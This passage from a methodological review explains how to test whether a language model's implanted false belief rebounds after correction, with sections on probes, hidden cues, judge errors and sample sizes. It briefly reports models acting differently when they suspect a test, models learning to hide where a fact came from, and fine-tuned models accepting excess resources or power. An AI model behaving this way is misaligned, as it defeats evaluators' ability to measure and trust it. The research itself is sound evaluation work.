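Sutradhar and Roger found a different mismatch when they tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked field before each document, and then put new false facts in that field. On questions about consequences and estimates, the model used most kinds of false fact nearly as often as models trained on documents about that one fact. But it abandoned the false fact more often than those models did when a user pushed back. In the pushback test, a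 user asked what the model knew about the claim, then asked whether it was sure, and finally said that authoritative references stated the opposite. They counted the belief as held only if the model asserted it at the start and again after both objections.

Researchers should also challenge a corrected model when it gives the true answer. If the model answers "350 °F" and then switches to "450 °F" when a user objects, some of the old belief may remain. Truthfully trained models need the same challenge, since some models change their answer after any objection. The user shouldn't mention 450 °F, because the model might copy it.

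In the same study, Sutradhar and Roger raised the model's scores on several tests by rewarding it for using the fact without naming the prompt as its source. They warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. A developer who tunes a correction until the model does well on the oven test will need a different test to find out whether the correction worked.

### What internal signals can show

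A probe, the simple classifier used earlier to find traces of white bears, can also detect signs that a model treats a statement as true. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on a model's activity while it read true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied the probes to the implanted claims. For most claims implanted by prompts or documents, the probes classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false. Prompted beliefs therefore looked genuine on this test, although the model often abandoned them when challenged.

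In a harder test, the researchers then implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in one model and trained probes to tell true from false, testing each probe on a fact it had not seen. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false event dated after the model's original training data ended. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, though. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that.

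A model's activity can also contain "leftover" information that later steps never use, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B by telling it to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke its activity into thousands of components, called features, and ranked them by how much a truth probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

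Removing features from both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing random features changed 1%, and removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, even though those features had the largest effect on the probe's reading. A probe that still detects "450 °F" after a correction may be reading a trace that no longer influences anything. Researchers can test this by removing the trace and checking whether the oven programs change.

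A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that altering some internal activity changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from that activity. Internal signals are therefore better for explaining a change in behaviour than for deciding whether a rebound has occurred.

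### When to test

An effect measured right after the correction may not last, because unlearned knowledge can return during later training on other subjects. Researchers should save every model at this point, test one copy immediately, and test another after training it on ordinary text that never mentions baking. All four groups need the same extra training. Researchers should calculate the later rebound only from scores taken after that training, because the training may itself change how often models choose 450 °F.

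To test the effect of brief re-exposure, the researchers might train a third copy on 20 documents that give the false temperature and then repeat the oven test. Suppose that before re-exposure, corrected models set 12% of their programs to 450 °F, whether or not they had learned the falsehood earlier. If the figure then rises to 40% in those that had learned it and to 15% in those that hadn't, the first group must have kept something that made relearning easier, which would be residual influence. To show a rebound, the researchers would also have to re-expose the replay groups and find that the correction had increased the effect of the falsehood. They shouldn't use the re-exposed copies in any later test, because the re-exposure taught them the falsehood again.

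### Unknown cues and suspicion of being tested

After a correction, a model may still express the falsehood, but only when the prompt has a particular feature, such as the name of a website. If the developer doesn't know which feature matters, the tests should vary many features at once. Five features with two settings each, such as code or plain text and English or Korean, give 32 combinations. Using each combination equally often lets researchers estimate the effect of every feature from all the answers. If the developer still has the false documents, some prompts should also include names and formats from them.

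The worst combination will look bad partly by chance. If a model sets 30% of its programs to 450 °F in every combination, and the researchers collect 50 programs for each, the highest of the 32 results will typically be about 43%. They should use one set of models to find suspicious cues and another to check them. They could still miss a rare cue that nobody thought to try.

One setting to vary is whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would accept more resources or power than its task needed. With reasoning switched on, it gave the proper answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on good advice, a difference that chance could explain. With reasoning switched off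 and the weights unchanged, the gap was 30.4 points.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that suspicion can bias results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is being watched or badly because a simulation has no real consequences. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of a test changed its behaviour, and another in which adding or removing its remarks about being tested had little effect.

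Suspicion of being tested would distort a rebound study most if it differed between groups. For example, correction documents written like quiz questions might teach a model to answer "350 °F" in anything that resembles a quiz, without changing the ordinary oven programs it writes. Researchers can write each task in two versions, one like an exam question and one like a real user's request, and compare them in all four groups. Kaplan had two models rate how test-like each question looked, and found at least as much change on the most test-like questions as on the others.

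### Reliable tests and fallible judges

Before comparing groups, researchers need to know how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Unstable questions accounted for much of the apparent backfire in people, and models also vary from one answer to the next. Kaplan asked every version of a model each question twice. On the questions about resources and power, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance. The same model's scores also differed by up to 3 points between servers, so researchers should test all four groups on the same server.

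Paraphrases of the same question aren't independent questions. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and based the margin of error on 30 questions, not 180. For the same reason, ten oven tasks with different foods, appliances and users would be more informative than ten rewordings of one task.

A short program can read the temperature from oven code, but longer answers usually need a judge, often another language model. Kaplan's gave the same label to 98.5% of replies when it scored them twice. Consistency isn't accuracy, though, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how such mistakes affect a measured rate:

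reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Here sensitivity is the share of answers relying on the falsehood that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly clears. If both are 90% and the true rate is 30%, the judge reports 34%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the same formula in reverse:

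true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge makes these errors equally often in all four groups, a true rebound of 10 points will appear as 8. A judge that errs more in one group is a greater danger. Corrected models might write "some recipes say 450 °F, but that is too hot", and the judge might count this as stating the falsehood. If its specificity fell to 80% for those models, a true rate of 30% would be measured as 41% instead of 34%. If this happened only in models that had once learned the falsehood, it would appear as a 7-point rebound.

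Such errors can reverse a comparison. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, using a correction that assumed the judge was equally accurate on both. The resulting estimate favoured the wrong model with high confidence. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers generally can't assume a judge's error rates on one AI agent apply to another. People should therefore label a random sample of answers from each group without knowing which group each answer came from.

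Slocum and colleagues left unclear answers out of their scores. This is reasonable for comparing clear beliefs, but it could make a false belief appear to rebound when it hasn't. Suppose that before a correction, 30 of 100 answers rely on the falsehood and 70 on the truth. Afterwards, 30 still rely on the falsehood, 30 rely on the truth, and 40 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear answers raises the false-belief rate from 30% to 50%, although the number of false answers hasn't changed.

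### Why the trained model is the unit

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so two models trained on the same material can end up different. A number called the seed sets these choices. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on insecure code made models behave worse in general. With one seed, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was slightly worse than a copy trained on secure code, by 0.33 points on the study's alignment scale (p = 0.057). With another seed, it was better by 0.37 points (p = 0.038).

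The spread between runs depends on the measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. All three versions always reasoned in Greek, but the share of responses without a final answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%.

Asking each model more questions can't remove the variation between models trained in the same way. Suppose the true share of oven programs set to 450 °F has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across such models. The measured share would have a standard deviation of about 13 points with 100 programs per model, and about 12 with 10,000. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) therefore treats the independently trained run as the unit of the experiment.

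Counting programs instead of models can make a study seem far more certain than it is. With one model per group and 1,000 programs from each, the standard error of the 10-point rebound in the cake example would appear to be about 2.5 points, which looks like overwhelming evidence. But variation between models makes the real standard error about 24 points, so chance alone would produce a rebound at least that large about a third of the time. Many studies have this weakness because training is expensive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and training data, and acknowledges that its margins of error don't capture the full variation between training runs.

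### How many models?

For four independent groups of equal size, the number of models needed in each is approximately:

models per group = 4 × spread² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ rebound²

The first 4 is there because the rebound combines scores from four groups, each with its own uncertainty. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rebound of the stated size. If the spread is 12 points and the rebound is 10, the study needs 46 models per group, or 184 in all.

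Matching can reduce this number. The researchers would train models in sets of four, with the same seed and the same order of documents wherever possible, and calculate one rebound for each set. If a lucky ordering raises all four scores, the subtraction removes its effect. If matching reduces the remaining spread to 4 points per model, the formula gives 6 sets. But the formula is for a known spread, and the uncertainty from estimating it with so few sets raises the number to about 8 sets, or 32 models.

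Starting the corrected and replayed copies in a set from the same saved model saves computing time, but the copies are then not independent. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats such continuations as repeated measurements of one run. Analysing one rebound per set accounts for this dependence.

Matching may help less than researchers hope. In the first study of capital cities, the extra harm that correction did to falsely trained models had a standard deviation of about 25 points across the three runs. That is close to the 24 points expected from four unmatched models with a standard deviation of 12 each. The runs used different countries, which probably added to the variation.

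A small pilot study gives only a rough estimate of the spread between runs. Knopov and Shvai estimated that one comparison of training methods needed 12 runs per method, but they had calculated the spread from two runs of each, so the number needed could be anywhere from 4 to 3,542. They recommend planning with a cautiously high estimate of the spread and using at least five runs per method.

Repeating the experiment with the cake claim shows only whether that correction causes a rebound. To learn about corrections in general, researchers need many claims. They could use a different claim in each matched set, but the spread would then include differences between claims, so they would probably need more sets.

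### Fixing the main test in advance

Running seven kinds of test at three times gives 21 chances to find a rebound. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about 66% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by 21 and requires a p-value below 0.24%. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rebound, the unmatched study would then need 87 models per group instead of 46. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 21, the next with 5% ÷ 20 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

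Researchers can save money by choosing one main test before training starts and treating the rest as secondary. A good main test would be the share of oven programs set to 450 °F or its Celsius equivalent, measured immediately after a stated amount of correction. A script can score this without a judge. The researchers should also state in their plan how many models they will train and what they will do if some truthfully trained models can't write working oven programs. To call the result a rebound, they must also show that the corrected models use the false figure more than the replayed models do. This second check doesn't increase false alarms, because the result has to pass both.

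Kaplan's study shows why a promising result should be tested again on new data. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, one showed a drop of about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions about that behaviour, and the drop was 12 points. When researchers choose a test because it gave a large effect, the effect is likely to shrink on retesting because of regression to the mean.

### Showing that there is no large rebound

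A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a correction is safe, since the study may have been too small to detect harm. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any effect is small. Researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. In Knopov and Shvai's case study, two training methods had almost the same scores, but with only two runs of each, the study had about a 3% chance of establishing that any difference was too small to matter.

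For the cake model, the researchers might decide to tolerate a rebound of up to 5 points. They would calculate a 90% confidence interval for the rebound and check whether its upper end is below 5. A full equivalence test would also require the lower end to be above −5, but a correction that greatly reduces the falsehood's influence shouldn't count as a failure. The table shows how to read some possible results.

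| 90% interval for the rebound | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2 to 4 points | No rebound larger than 5 points |
| 1 to 4 points | Probably a rebound, but smaller than 5 points |
| −6 to 8 points | Undecided |
| 6 to 14 points | A rebound larger than 5 points |

Ruling out a 5-point rebound takes more models than detecting a 10-point one. If the true rebound is zero, an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point rebound requires about 143 models per group without matching. If matching reduces the spread to 4 points, it requires about 16 matched sets, plus one or two to allow for the small sample. A study with 8 matched sets could therefore have a good chance of detecting a 10-point rebound but often fail to rule out a 5-point one.
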